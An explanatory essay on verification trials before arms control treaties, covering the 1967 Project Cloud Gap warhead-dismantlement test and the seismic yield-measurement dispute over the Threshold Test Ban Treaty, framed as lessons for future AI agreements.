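# Verification trials and data exchanges held before arms control treaties, and what they suggest for AI agreements

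## What a verification trial is and why states hold one before a treaty binds them

Arms control treaties limit or ban weapons, and many include rules for verification, which is how the parties judge whether the others are complying. Verification methods include satellites, seismometers, written declarations of what a state owns, and inspections of factories and missile bases. In a verification trial, one or more states rehearse such methods before they become binding. Governments and scientists have held many trials since the 1960s, in which they have rehearsed dismantling warheads in front of mock inspectors, measured each other's nuclear explosions, and exchanged figures on chemical weapons stocks. Some of these trials were followed by treaties that are now in force, while others were followed by no treaty or by one that is still not in force after thirty years.

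No treaty yet limits the development of advanced AI, but governments have begun to evaluate AI models together, and engineers have begun to test ways of checking what AI hardware is doing. Knowing how much the older trials contributed to their treaties can inform expectations for these newer ones.

No verification system catches every violation, and negotiators do not require one to. The usual standard in arms control is "effective verification", which Edward Ifft, in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, defines as the ability to detect militarily or politically significant cheating in time to take corrective action. Ifft was deputy head of the US delegation that negotiated that treaty with the Soviet Union in 1974. A method can meet this standard even if it misses trivial violations, but not if it detects a large one too late. Ifft adds that different people will interpret the standard differently,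 so two experts could disagree about whether the same trial succeeded. Verification that meets the standard is meant to reassure states. *Coming to Terms with Security*, a 2003 handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues that good verification can persuade a state that giving up a weapon will improve its security.

### From negotiation to entry into force

A treaty becomes binding in stages, sometimes with decades between them. Negotiators settle a text, and representatives of each state sign it. If the signature is subject to ratification, it does not yet bind the state. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a signatory at this point must only refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Ratification is the state's formal consent to the treaty's obligations. Before ratifying, a government has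 time to win approval at home, which in the United States means a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and to pass any laws the treaty requires. The treaty binds its parties from the date it enters into force. Two states can bring a treaty into force by exchanging their instruments of ratification. A treaty among many states commonly requires a fixed number of ratifications, sometimes including those of particular states.

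That last condition can be very hard to meet. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in 1996 but cannot enter into force until all 44 listed states with nuclear technology have ratified it. The CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force, reports that 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified by July 2026. Nine of the 44 had no ratification in place, including China, Russia and the United States. Russia had ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023 (Council on Foreign Relations, *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). Meanwhile, more than 90 per cent of the treaty's 337 monitoring facilities are already running.

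A trial can take place at any stage before a treaty enters into force. The United States rehearsed the verified dismantlement of warheads in 1967 to support its own proposal, with no signed treaty in place. CTBTO staff practised an on-site inspection in Jordan in 2014, eighteen years after the test ban treaty opened for signature. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, on 3 July 1974. The two countries measured each other's explosions in August and September 1988, fourteen years after signature but before ratification, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990. For much of the time between signature and the trial, both governments kept to the limit without having ratified it. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes in its summary of the treaty that each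 had announced in 1976 that it would observe the limit pending ratification.

States have practical reasons to hold a trial early. Once a treaty is in force, changing its verification rules means amending it, and every party has to agree unless the text provides otherwise. If a rehearsal reveals a flaw before then, negotiators only have to redraft the text. The host, meaning the party whose site or equipment is under examination, learns what inspectors would see before it has any duty to let them in. A trial also gives a government results to show a sceptical legislature, though these may not be enough. The US Senate rejected the comprehensive test ban by 51 votes to 48 in October 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016). Trial seismic networks had by then been running on and off for fifteen years, but opponents argued that US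 adversaries would find ways to cheat undetected.

### Three kinds of trial

Trials differ most obviously in who takes part.

- A state can test the methods on itself, with its own people playing both host and inspector. The United States did this in 1967 in Field Test 34 of Project Cloud Gap, a programme for testing whether arms control measures were technically feasible.
- Two rivals can measure each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did at their nuclear test sites in 1988.
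- Many states can run a trial network together, as seismologists from dozens of countries did before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, pooling readings from stations on their own soil.

### What a trial can test

A trial of any form can test whether the method detects a breach, what secrets it exposes, whether the procedures work in practice, and whether the other side will cooperate, though few trials test all four equally well.

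Detection is only partly a matter for the laboratory, because a reading becomes evidence of a breach only after calibration, which means measuring cases with a known true value to establish how the instrument's readings relate to the true quantity. Seismologists can estimate the yield of an underground explosion (its energy in kilotons of TNT equivalent) from the shaking it causes thousands of kilometres away. The estimate depends on the type of rock at the test site, its water content and the route the waves take through the earth. For Soviet tests, Ifft recalls, the uncertainty was wide enough that the same data could support a figure above or below 150 kilotons. Outside scientists had no well-measured explosions at the Soviet site to calibrate against. Work in Nevada could not supply these, but a trial at the Soviet site could. Every trial of detection is limited by the fact that the host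 is not trying to cheat, so a method that correctly measures an announced explosion may do worse against a state that is trying to hide one.

The host also wants to know what inspectors will learn beyond what they came to check, and finding out is laborious. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for making the country's warheads, provided about 28 man-months of work to identify the classified information that inspection teams had seen during the 1967 field test. The commission's memorandum *Project Cloud Gap* (1967) gives this figure and records that the commission's staff had doubted the test's value. A state can discover such leaks only by letting somebody inspect, and it is safest to start with its own citizens.

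A treaty can also fail because of its inspection procedures. Inspectors need visas, transport for their instruments, agreed hours of access and a record of the visit that both sides accept. The method tested in 1988 required a cable in a second hole near the one that held the bomb, at a closed military site in a rival's territory. Ifft calls the operations logistically complicated, though both sides were satisfied with the results.

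Cooperation is the one item that a state cannot test alone, and it has also been the decisive one. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests because of a dispute over on-site inspections. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*, Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many to allow. Ifft attributes the failure to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's resistance to such inspections. The three governments settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and went on testing underground. Even a flawless rehearsal by American scientists in Nevada that year could not have shown whether Khrushchev would admit inspectors. A trial between rivals does give some evidence of cooperation, because each government has to let the other's experts in.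 But that evidence covers one occasion under one leadership, and a government that opens a site once may still refuse the next request.

### The conflict between assurance and secrecy

An inspector wants to see enough to be convinced that the host is complying, but the host fears that an inspector who sees that much will also learn its secrets. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control of any kind. In the paper's example, inspectors who visit a military base to confirm that it holds no prohibited weapons may also learn things that make the base easier to attack or help their government judge the host's other forces. A workable agreement has to be transparent enough that cheating would probably be detected, while keeping the host safe from whatever else the inspectors learn. If no level of access does both, the states will not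 reach an agreement, even if both would be better off with one.

Their model makes the problem more exact. State B might arm, and state A is watching. In any period B can secretly invest in arms at a cost *k*, with a chance *λ* that the attempt succeeds. If it fails, A detects it with probability *τ*. Avoiding an arms race or a war saves the two states a surplus *S*, and the most A can offer B for good behaviour is the whole of that surplus. Write *G* for what B gains by becoming newly armed, compared with what it would get if A caught it and ended the deal, and let *δ*, a number a little below 1, discount the future. When B admits no inspectors, a deal can hold only if

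*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

The right side is the expected gain from cheating, less its cost. The left side is the reward that B would forfeit, multiplied by the chance that A finds out, either because the new weapons now exist or because A spotted the failed attempt. Suppose, using invented figures, that *S* is 5, *G* is 50, *λ* is 0.1, *k* is 1 and *δ* is close to 1. Cheating then has an expected net gain of 4, and B will keep the deal only if A would detect at least 78 per cent of failed attempts. If A's satellites and spies would catch only half, B has to let inspectors in to raise the figure. But inspections can also improve A's prospects in a war and worsen B's, and if they do so by enough, A does better by breaking the deal and exploiting what it has learned.

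Coe and Vaynman support the argument with three historical cases, which together account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which governments could count through espionage. During the Cold War, too, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

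Other scholars have put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that the politics is difficult largely because of this same conflict, since each side refuses the intrusive monitoring that would satisfy the other side's hawks. That seems right, but it does not explain why the same two rivals agree to inspections only some of the time. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives domestic change a larger role, arguing that the uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible.

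The model also leaves out the uncertainty that makes trials useful, because it assumes that both states already know how well monitoring detects cheating and how much it would reveal. Real governments have to guess, and officials whose job is to protect secrets are likely to overestimate how much monitoring would reveal. A trial gives them a better estimate, which may be better or worse than they feared. The model also has no false alarms, since A never sees signs of cheating where there was none. In real yield measurements, an honest test just under 150 kilotons could look like a violation. A trial that reduces the measurement error helps protect an honest state from false accusations, as well as helping the other state detect cheating.

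Negotiators have eased the conflict with managed access and information barriers. Managed access rules let a host shroud or withhold secrets unrelated to compliance during an inspection. An information barrier is equipment that measures secret data but shows the inspector only an agreed result, such as yes or no. The inspector then has to trust that whatever the host hides is irrelevant to compliance, or that the equipment reports the right result. Much of the later history of verification trials concerns whether that trust is reasonable.

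### The main trials

The table lists the main trials by date, with the status of each treaty in December 2026. The START treaties limited long-range nuclear weapons. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, describes how the last of them, New START, was extended for five years in 2021. The treaty has since expired.

| Trial | Date | Participants | Treaty or proposal served | Present status |
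|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Cloud Gap, Field Test 34 | 1967 | United States alone | US proposal to halt production of nuclear material for weapons | No treaty |
| Trial seismic networks | From 1984 | Dozens of states | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Not in force; nine required ratifications missing |
| Chemical weapons trial inspections and data exchanges | From 1986 | Many states; the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) for the main data exchange | Chemical Weapons Convention | In force since 1997 |
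| Joint Verification Experiment | August and September 1988 | United States and Soviet Union | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | In force since 1990 |
| Black Sea warhead measurement | 1989 | Private US scientists and Soviet scientists | Proposed limits on nuclear cruise missiles at sea | No treaty limits on these missiles |
| Official trials before START | 1989 to 1990 | United States and Soviet Union | START | In force 1994, expired 2009; New START expired February 2026 |
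| Warhead dismantlement trials | From 1996 | Several groups, including the United States and Russia, and Britain and Norway | None | No treaty |

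## Project Cloud Gap: the United States tests arms inspection on itself, 1963 to 1969

The United States set up its Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961, and its director, William Foster, made inspection one of the agency's first research subjects. He led a study group with members from the Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA, which finished its work in August 1962. The group believed existing technology could support an arms control agreement, but was struck by how little anyone knew about what inspectors could achieve in practice. The State Department's *Report of the Inspection Study Group* calls for taking equipment and techniques "off the shelf, into the field" to find the minimum inspection an agreement would need.

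Foster's agency had no tanks, airfields or missile plants to inspect, but the Defense Department did. The two formed Project Cloud Gap in 1962, according to the agency's internal history of its work under President Lyndon Johnson (Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 2025). Money was short from the beginning, and in the early years budget and staffing largely determined which tests went ahead. According to the CIA's *Meeting of Steering Committee for Project Cloud Gap (ACDA)* (1963), the staff proposed a $2.5 million programme, but a Defense Department official said it would probably cost ten times as much, and the others at the meeting generally agreed.

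### The other field tests

The first test began in October 1963 at Fort Hood, an army base in Texas. Over five months, four-man teams with fairly free access tried to count the base's armoured vehicles, and the staff used the experience to write a manual of inspection procedures. In spring 1964, observers at seven ground posts, supported by 41 reconnaissance flights, watched a large, unconcealed movement of troops and supplies before a military exercise. Later tests covered ground forces at five army installations and aircraft at sixteen airfields. All of these tests were designed for a hypothetical treaty limiting conventional forces.

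Two other tests dealt with nuclear arms. In the first, between September 1964 and March 1965, inspectors at four missile factories tried to establish how many missiles the plants were making and shipping. Some had access to the production areas, while others had to stay at the perimeter, and their presence ranged from continuous to one visit a month. The organisers deliberately tried to get production and shipments past them. In the second, in early 1967, inspectors in Arizona and Nevada searched from the ground and the air for traces of underground nuclear explosions, and sampled air and soil gas for radioactivity.

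The agency credited the conventional forces tests with the first quantitative measurements of how well various inspection techniques worked. But its history gives no detection rates and lists most of the final reports as confidential, so the value of the tests is hard to judge, apart from the practice they gave the staff. The CIA's *Comments on Memorandum from Mr. Richard B. Freund* (1964) records that when Britain asked about taking part that year, a CIA official who dealt with the project advised waiting a year or so, until Cloud Gap had enough experience to be shown to foreigners. British and American inspectors eventually ran a joint test on Salisbury Plain, in southern England, in summer 1968. They combined observers, aerial reconnaissance and unmanned sensors, and officials from NATO and elsewhere came to watch.

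According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the joint project ended on 13 September 1967 because Congress, acting on the defence appropriations bill for fiscal 1968, required the Defense Department to withdraw. The work passed to a new Field Operations Division inside the agency, which had to reimburse the Defense Department for any further help, and testing continued for at least another year. A story circulating online says instead that the government abandoned the programme after a helicopter crashed during a mock inspection and killed several team members. The agency's account of the field tests mentions no crash. An official history might well leave out a fatal accident, so this doesn't prove that none happened, but Congress's decision is enough to explain the end of the joint project.

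### The uranium offer behind Field Test 34

When Congress's decision took effect, inspectors were in the middle of Cloud Gap's most ambitious exercise, Field Test 34. The test grew out of an American offer to move uranium out of military use. The final report, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), recounts the successive offers. In 1960 the United States offered to set aside 30,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium if the Soviet Union did the same. In 1962 it proposed 50,000 kilograms each, and in 1963 it offered 60,000 kilograms in return for 40,000. Soviet diplomats rejected these offers for several reasons, including that such transfers were "not disarmament". They had a point, since a country could hand over uranium from storage and keep all its bombs.

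Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, tried to answer this objection in September 1965. He proposed that each country obtain the uranium by destroying nuclear weapons in a demonstration that the other could inspect. The United States would add plutonium from the same weapons if the Soviet Union did likewise, and the International Atomic Energy Agency or a similar body would then monitor the material.

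The planners' concept kept inspectors away from the dismantling, the most secret step. A host would bring a batch of weapons into a compound, where inspectors could look at the casings. Its own staff would then dismantle the weapons behind a fence, out of sight. Inspectors would watch the explosives burn, see the scrap destroyed and analyse the recovered uranium and plutonium. The organisers tested their own inspectors with both of the ways a host could cheat under this arrangement. The host could deliver less uranium than it declared, or it could feed in dummy weapons packed with uranium from elsewhere and keep the real ones.

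### Forty real weapons and thirty-two fakes

The test ran from 21 June to 20 October 1967. No single American plant carried out every step of retiring a weapon, so the organisers used four: Pantex in Texas for inspecting and dismantling the weapons, Rocky Flats in Colorado for the plutonium, the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for the uranium, and Paducah in Kentucky for the remaining parts. The Atomic Energy Commission supplied 40 real weapons of five types, all due for retirement.

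The 32 fakes came in four designs of increasing quality:

- A practice bomb contained a small ball of plutonium. The designers expected a Geiger counter to expose it, because the radioactivity was in the wrong place.
- A dummy artillery shell held some uranium of the wrong isotope, which an instrument that identifies isotopes should have revealed.
- A training version of a hydrogen bomb looked right until somebody saw an X-ray of it.
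- A training warhead from the Hawk anti-aircraft missile, with a mock nuclear device inside, was good enough that the designers expected it to pass every inspection.

The 26 inspectors were military officers, one of them retired, with some background in nuclear weapons or chemistry and ten days of training for the test. They formed two groups, each with a chief inspector, two teams of two and two teams of four. Each group examined two batches of 18 items, with ten real weapons and eight fakes in each batch. The inspectors did not know the mix. They were told to call an item real unless they had evidence that it was fake.

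Teams had one of four levels of access to the weapons. At the lowest level, they could weigh a weapon and measure its outside, with tape over the markings and access doors. At the second, they could look through open doors and run a Geiger counter over the surface. The third added cameras, neutron counters and gamma spectrometers, which identify radioactive materials by the energy of their radiation. At the highest level, teams could also study X-ray plates. Teams with more access to the weapons generally also had more freedom elsewhere in the plants. Specialists from the Atomic Energy Commission followed the teams and noted every classified item that came into view.

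### The exchange of secrets for assurance

Afterwards, the organisers asked a group of anonymous weapons experts to score how valuable the information from each level would be to a foreign country. The table shows their average scores alongside the test results.

| Highest form of access | Classified items exposed | Experts' score for value | Real weapons called real | Fakes called fake | All calls correct |
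|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside of the weapon only | 34 | 8.6 | 85% | 3% | 49% |
| Open doors and Geiger counter | 41 | 18.1 | 90% | 40% | 68% |
| Cameras and radiation detectors | 60 | 27.4 | 92% | 53% | 75% |
| X-ray plates | 112 | 97.2 | 95% | 62% | 81% |

At the lowest level, the teams scored 49 per cent, about what they would have got by tossing a coin. Calling every weapon real would have scored 56 per cent, because ten of every 18 were real. The teams fell short of that because they called 15 per cent of the real weapons fake and caught only 3 per cent of the fakes. Seeing the outside of the weapons had not helped them, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that many calls at this level were mostly guesses. The 81 per cent at the highest level was a real improvement on 56 per cent, but the teams still missed more than a third of the fakes. No team got a whole batch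 right at any level, and the best result was 17 weapons out of 18.

A treaty inspector would need to spot only one fake to raise the alarm. If each call is independent, a team with a Geiger counter that has a 40 per cent chance of catching each of eight fakes would find at least one 98 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for a team restricted to the outside. But teams with a Geiger counter also called one real weapon in ten a fake, so an honest host presenting ten real weapons would face at least one false accusation 65 per cent of the time. With X-rays, the figure is still 40 per cent. Assuming independence also overstates the chance of detection, because eight identical fakes would tend to pass or fail together.

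The quality of the fakes matters even more. The designers intended a competent inspector to catch none of them at the lowest level of access, then a quarter, a half and three quarters as access rose. The actual rates, from 3 to 62 per cent, were roughly as planned, so officers with brief training could find most of the flaws that the designers had left for them. But these rates do not predict how well the same officers would do against a government that built all its fakes to the standard of the Hawk.

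Each increase in access also exposed more classified items than the one before and improved accuracy less. Opening the doors and allowing a Geiger counter exposed seven more items and raised the share of correct calls by 19 percentage points. The cameras and radiation detectors exposed 19 more items and added 7 points, and the X-rays exposed 52 more and added about 6. By this measure, a negotiator would stop at the Geiger counter. Practice may account for part of the improvement, though, because the batches were identical and teams worked faster the second time they saw the same weapons.

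The counts also weight all secrets equally, and experts disagreed about which mattered most. The anonymous evaluators thought that knowing where the nuclear material sat inside a weapon was less useful to a foreign power than a close look at the outside. Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission took nearly the opposite view. They warned in their November 1967 memorandum that access beyond external features and weight, for example with a portable Geiger counter, had revealed extremely sensitive design information, particularly about some of the thermonuclear weapons. If they were right, the access that looks like a good trade in the table revealed more important secrets than the counts suggest.

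Of the 34 items leaked at the lowest level, 21 came from walking through the plants and only two from inspecting the weapons themselves. Inspectors worked out the dimensions of nuclear components from empty shipping containers, which the commission treated as unclassified when no weapon was nearby. One team collected a tiny radioactive sample in a work area, and analyzing it revealed another secret. Nobody had tried to hide anything, since the purpose was to find out what would leak. The agency calculated that a purpose-built facility would reduce the 34 items to one. It would help much less at the highest level, where 59 items would remain, nearly all of them visible in the X-rays.

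The totals overstate the loss in that they count some secrets more than once, when inspectors could learn them at different plants. Without the repeats, there were 60 items at the highest level of access and 33 at the lowest. The officers' notes, sketches and photographs also captured, on average, only 56 per cent of the classified items on view. But a rival government could send weapons designers as its inspectors, and they might notice more.

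The experts also scored a fifth level, complete access to the dismantling, which the organisers never tried in the field. They gave it 445, more than four times the score for X-rays, partly because some of them valued a complete weapon design extremely highly. Five teams from the commission's laboratories then judged the same weapons on paper, using the information inspectors would have at each level. They caught 8 per cent of the fakes from the outside and 58 per cent with X-rays, so their greater expertise had not helped much. With complete access they made no mistakes. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, one level of access gave assurance and another could protect secrets, but no level did both.

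### Planned cheating in the laboratories

Even if every weapon was real, inspectors still had to know how much uranium was recovered. They could not work this out by weighing everything that entered and left, because the scales were unreliable, plants kept records differently and inspectors made arithmetic errors. The worst discrepancy for a batch was 800 pounds, which was only about 3 per cent of the batch's weight but equal to 93 per cent of the fissile material recovered from it. The agency's remedy was to weigh the uranium and plutonium separately, on laboratory scales.

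Chemical analysis did no better while the host controlled the laboratory. Plant staff tampered with instruments or swapped materials, usually to make uranium appear about 2 per cent richer than it was. Some inspectors did the analysis themselves, while others watched technicians do it. In a second exercise at Oak Ridge, the inspectors kept custody of the samples, but the equipment still belonged to the host. Across the whole test, the teams carried out 504 operations on samples. The staff interfered with 187 of them, and the inspectors caught seven of these cases, or about 4 per cent.

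Several of those seven detections depended on luck. Three came about because a doctored instrument was faulty and showed too little iron in samples where inspectors could see iron. Another came about because a technician mentioned, within earshot of the team, that somebody had changed a part overnight. The organisers repaired the instrument and briefed the technicians more fully, and their later cheating was more successful. Finally, they brought in the best qualified inspectors in the test, three professional scientists from the company that ran Oak Ridge, who missed all twelve attempts to cheat.

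The agency thought that even a 4 per cent chance of exposure was a substantial risk for a government and would probably tend to deter it. That seems optimistic, given how the detections happened and how quickly the staff learned to avoid repeating them. But the gain from such cheating was limited. Specialists who later reviewed the methods thought that a host could overstate its uranium by about 5 per cent before skilled analysts would probably notice. In the proposed exchange, this could have hidden a Soviet shortfall of about 1,900 kilograms out of 40,000. That weakness was less serious than the dummy weapons, which would have let a host keep real bombs while appearing to destroy them. It was also easier to fix, by letting inspectors use their own laboratory.

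### Objections and recommendations

The Atomic Energy Commission had doubts beyond the risk to secrets. US officials had already decided internally that it did not matter whether the weapons were real, as long as the agreed amount of uranium went to peaceful uses. The commission's staff therefore thought much of the test was irrelevant to the proposal. They had also expected few surprises, and the results did not change their minds. X-rays had revealed a great deal about weapon design but had not reliably distinguished real weapons from fakes. The staff wrote that the only way to be certain was to fire the weapons, which they considered neither acceptable nor sensible.

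Their argument holds if the aim was only to reduce the stock of uranium available for weapons. But it overlooks that Goldberg made his offer to answer the Soviet charge that moving uranium was not disarmament, and that charge stands if the weapons on show might be dummies. The empty shipping containers also count against the claim that the test would produce few surprises. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded instead that no one could anticipate every problem without a trial.

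The procedural results were encouraging. A team needed about 25 minutes to inspect a weapon, larger teams had no clear advantage over smaller ones, and most difficulties came from working at four sites with different security and safety rules. The agency recommended building a single facility for any real demonstration, with standard tools that would reveal no secrets. Staff would crush or smelt the non-nuclear parts before inspectors saw them and blend the uranium to disguise its original enrichment. Inspectors would analyse samples in a laboratory that they controlled completely. Americans would rehearse the whole inspection again before any foreigner arrived, using the same facility and the types of weapon that the United States planned to destroy.

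The test did not settle how much of the weapons inspectors should see. The agency recommended external inspection only, without radiation detectors, for a government that wanted to protect its secrets, and complete access for one that wanted to be reasonably certain. It left the choice to policymakers, who never had to make it because the United States and the Soviet Union reached no agreement on the transfer. Aftergood (2005), in *Once Upon a Time the US Led the World*, called the test "a road not taken", though he admired the decision to try out a policy before adopting it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* describes ways physicists have since proposed to confirm that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design. Several governments returned to the problem in the 1990s.

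American policy was already moving away from on-site inspection. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recalls that its early studies assumed verification would rely mainly on inspectors, and generally called for access so intrusive that it might not be politically acceptable. Later studies relied more on what the United States could observe on its own. On 6 October 1967, in the last weeks of Field Test 34, Assistant Secretary of Defense Paul Warnke said that a strategic weapons agreement with the Soviet Union might have to depend on such unilateral means.

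## The dispute over measuring Soviet nuclear tests, 1974 to 1988

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 depended largely on the unilateral means Warnke had foreseen. American officials expected to check its 150-kiloton limit with seismometers outside the Soviet Union, which the Nixon and Ford administrations thought accurate enough. Yet the treaty went unratified for sixteen years, and for most of the 1980s the official American reason was that nobody could measure Soviet tests well enough.

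According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended a limit of 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Before the Soviet side could reply, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the figure to 150 because the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. Seismology had little to do with the choice. Distant seismometers could have monitored any of the three limits, but the highest interfered least with American weapons work. Both writers had a stake in the dispute. Gregory van der Vink had directed a study of it for Congress, and Christopher Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private environmental group that was involved in it.

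### Why the treaty stayed unratified

The limit did not apply until 31 March 1976, which gave the two governments time to negotiate a companion treaty on nuclear explosions for purposes such as excavation. The delay also gave the United States time to test new warheads at two to seven times the limit. The Senate received both treaties that July.

Jimmy Carter, who became president in 1977, wanted to ban all nuclear tests and withdrew the treaties from the Senate. He had reason to avoid a vote, since opponents there might have attached conditions that ruled out a complete ban. Ronald Reagan's administration opposed any further limits on testing, and van der Vink and Paine think this gave it a reason to delay, because prompt ratification would have turned attention to a lower limit. It demanded better verification before ratification. On the eve of his October 1986 summit with the Soviet leader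 Mikhail Gorbachev in Iceland, Reagan promised to ask for the Senate's approval the following year, but the treaties would take effect only once Moscow had accepted new verification measures. In return, the House of Representatives dropped its attempt to ban all but the smaller tests, the New York Times reported that December. The Senate held hearings in January 1987 and again failed to approve the treaties, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet explosions with enough confidence.

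The treaty's protocol partly addressed those doubts by requiring each country to give the other the yields of two past tests from every geologically distinct testing area, so that seismologists could calibrate their estimates. But this exchange was to follow ratification, so the treaty could not provide the data to senators who wanted it before they voted. The two governments did not exchange the figures until June 1988. Between the start of the limit and ratification in 1990, the United States carried out about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278.

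### From ground motion to kilotons

Seismologists estimate yield in two steps. They first work out the explosion's seismic magnitude, usually from its P waves, the compressional waves that travel through the body of the earth much as sound travels through air and normally reach a station first. At each station they take the largest swing of the ground in the first few seconds, *A*, measured in nanometres from peak to trough, and the time in seconds that one cycle of the wave lasts, *T*. The magnitude *m* is then

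*m* = log(*A*/*T*) + *C*

where *C* corrects for the station's distance from the explosion. The logarithm is to base 10, so ten times as much motion adds one unit of magnitude. Averaging over many stations evens out local peculiarities in the rock.

The second step converts magnitude into yield, *q*, using a line fitted to explosions whose yields are known:

*m* = *a* + *b* log *q* + bias correction

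The US government kept its values of *a* and *b* secret, but Jack Evernden, a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey, and Gerald Marsh, a defence analyst at Argonne National Laboratory, published their own in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (1987). For large explosions in Nevada, their values give log *q* = 1.25*m* − 4.95. By this formula, a 150-kiloton test in Nevada has a magnitude of about 5.7. The largest Soviet tests after 1976 reached magnitude 6.2, which in Nevada would mean a yield of about 630 kilotons.

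The same bomb produces a bigger seismic signal at the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, than in Nevada. The Nevada site lies in a geologically young region, where movement between tectonic plates has left hot and perhaps partly molten rock at depth. That rock absorbs a large share of a P wave's energy, while the old, cold, solid rock under Semipalatinsk transmits the waves strongly. A formula based on Nevada tests could therefore overestimate Soviet yields. American scientists had met this problem on their own territory in 1965, when they fired a test called Longshot on an Alaskan island. Its announced yield was 80 kilotons, but the Nevada formula of the time gave 300 kilotons.

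The bias correction removes the excess from a magnitude before the conversion to yield. Because magnitude is logarithmic, a small change in the correction makes a large difference to the result. For a Soviet test of magnitude 6.2, Evernden and Marsh's formula gives these yields:

| Bias correction, in units of magnitude | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2, the official American value from 1977 | 355 kilotons |
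| 0.35 | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 175 kilotons |

By the same formula, the error over Longshot corresponds to a bias of 0.46.

Seismologists had no Soviet yields to work from, so they estimated the bias indirectly. One method compared P waves with Rayleigh waves, which travel along the earth's surface and largely avoid the hot rock. Evernden and Marsh did this for 33 Soviet explosions. The P waves, read with the Nevada formula, gave yields three to four times higher than the Rayleigh waves did. A correction of 0.35 made the two estimates agree for the Soviet Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya, and 0.45 worked better for Semipalatinsk.

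Rayleigh waves have their own weakness, because an explosion can distort them by releasing stress already stored in the rock. But hot rock also slows P waves, and Soviet bulletins had for decades published the arrival times of P waves from distant events at a station in Semipalatinsk. Those times also pointed to 0.45. A third method, based on the mix of frequencies in the signal, gave 0.35, with a possible error of 0.1. None of the three methods supported a value as low as 0.2.

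### What a "factor of two" means

Even with the right correction, estimates of the same explosion's yield vary. Officials usually described American accuracy as a "factor of two". This meant that if a test had a true yield of 150 kilotons, 95 per cent of estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and half would fall between 118 and 190.

Robert Barker, who led the American side in the test talks, told two Senate committees in early 1987 that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" have a true yield as high as 300. In *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), the study that van der Vink directed, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment objected that this wording made undetected tests at twice the limit sound almost certain.

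Suppose the Soviet Union fired a 300-kiloton test. About 95 per cent of estimates would fall between 150 and 600 kilotons, and the rest would be split equally above and below that range. The chance of an estimate of 150 kilotons or less, which would make the test appear legal, is therefore 2.5 per cent, or one in 40. The chance that two such tests would both appear legal is one in 1,600, and for three it is one in 64,000.

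Smaller violations are harder to catch. By the same statistics, a 200-kiloton test would read 150 or less about one time in five. The United States also could not treat every reading over 150 as a breach, since half of all tests at the limit would produce one. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that a violation was likely only if a test read 180 to 190 kilotons. With an uncertainty factor of two, that threshold is too low, because a quarter of tests at the limit would read above 190. It makes sense only with a more accurate method. With a factor of 1.3, about one test in 25 at the limit would read above 190.

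The odds of one in 1,600 and one in 64,000 also assume that the errors are independent. Random errors are, but a mistaken bias correction would skew every estimate in the same direction. If American seismologists subtracted too much, they would underestimate every Soviet test, and a Soviet government that knew this could exceed the limit repeatedly. It couldn't exploit random error this way, because it couldn't know beforehand whether a test would be overestimated or underestimated. Calibrating the Soviet site was therefore more useful than refining the statistics.

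Random error shrinks when seismologists combine several kinds of wave. If *n* independent methods each have an uncertainty factor *K*, the combined factor *F* is

*F* = *K*^(1/√*n*)

If each method is uncertain by a factor of 2, combining two reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. With three methods, the chance of measuring a 300-kiloton test as 150 kilotons or less would be under 1 in 2,000. Scientists at the Pentagon's research agency tried combining methods on explosions in Nevada. P waves alone had an uncertainty factor of 1.45 there, and two other measures had factors of 1.74 and 2.13, but all three together had a factor of 1.33. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the same approach would measure large Soviet tests to within a factor of 1.5 or 1.6, and that calibrating the test site would reduce this to 1.3. Officials kept quoting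 a factor of 2 partly because they had not adopted the newer methods in routine work.

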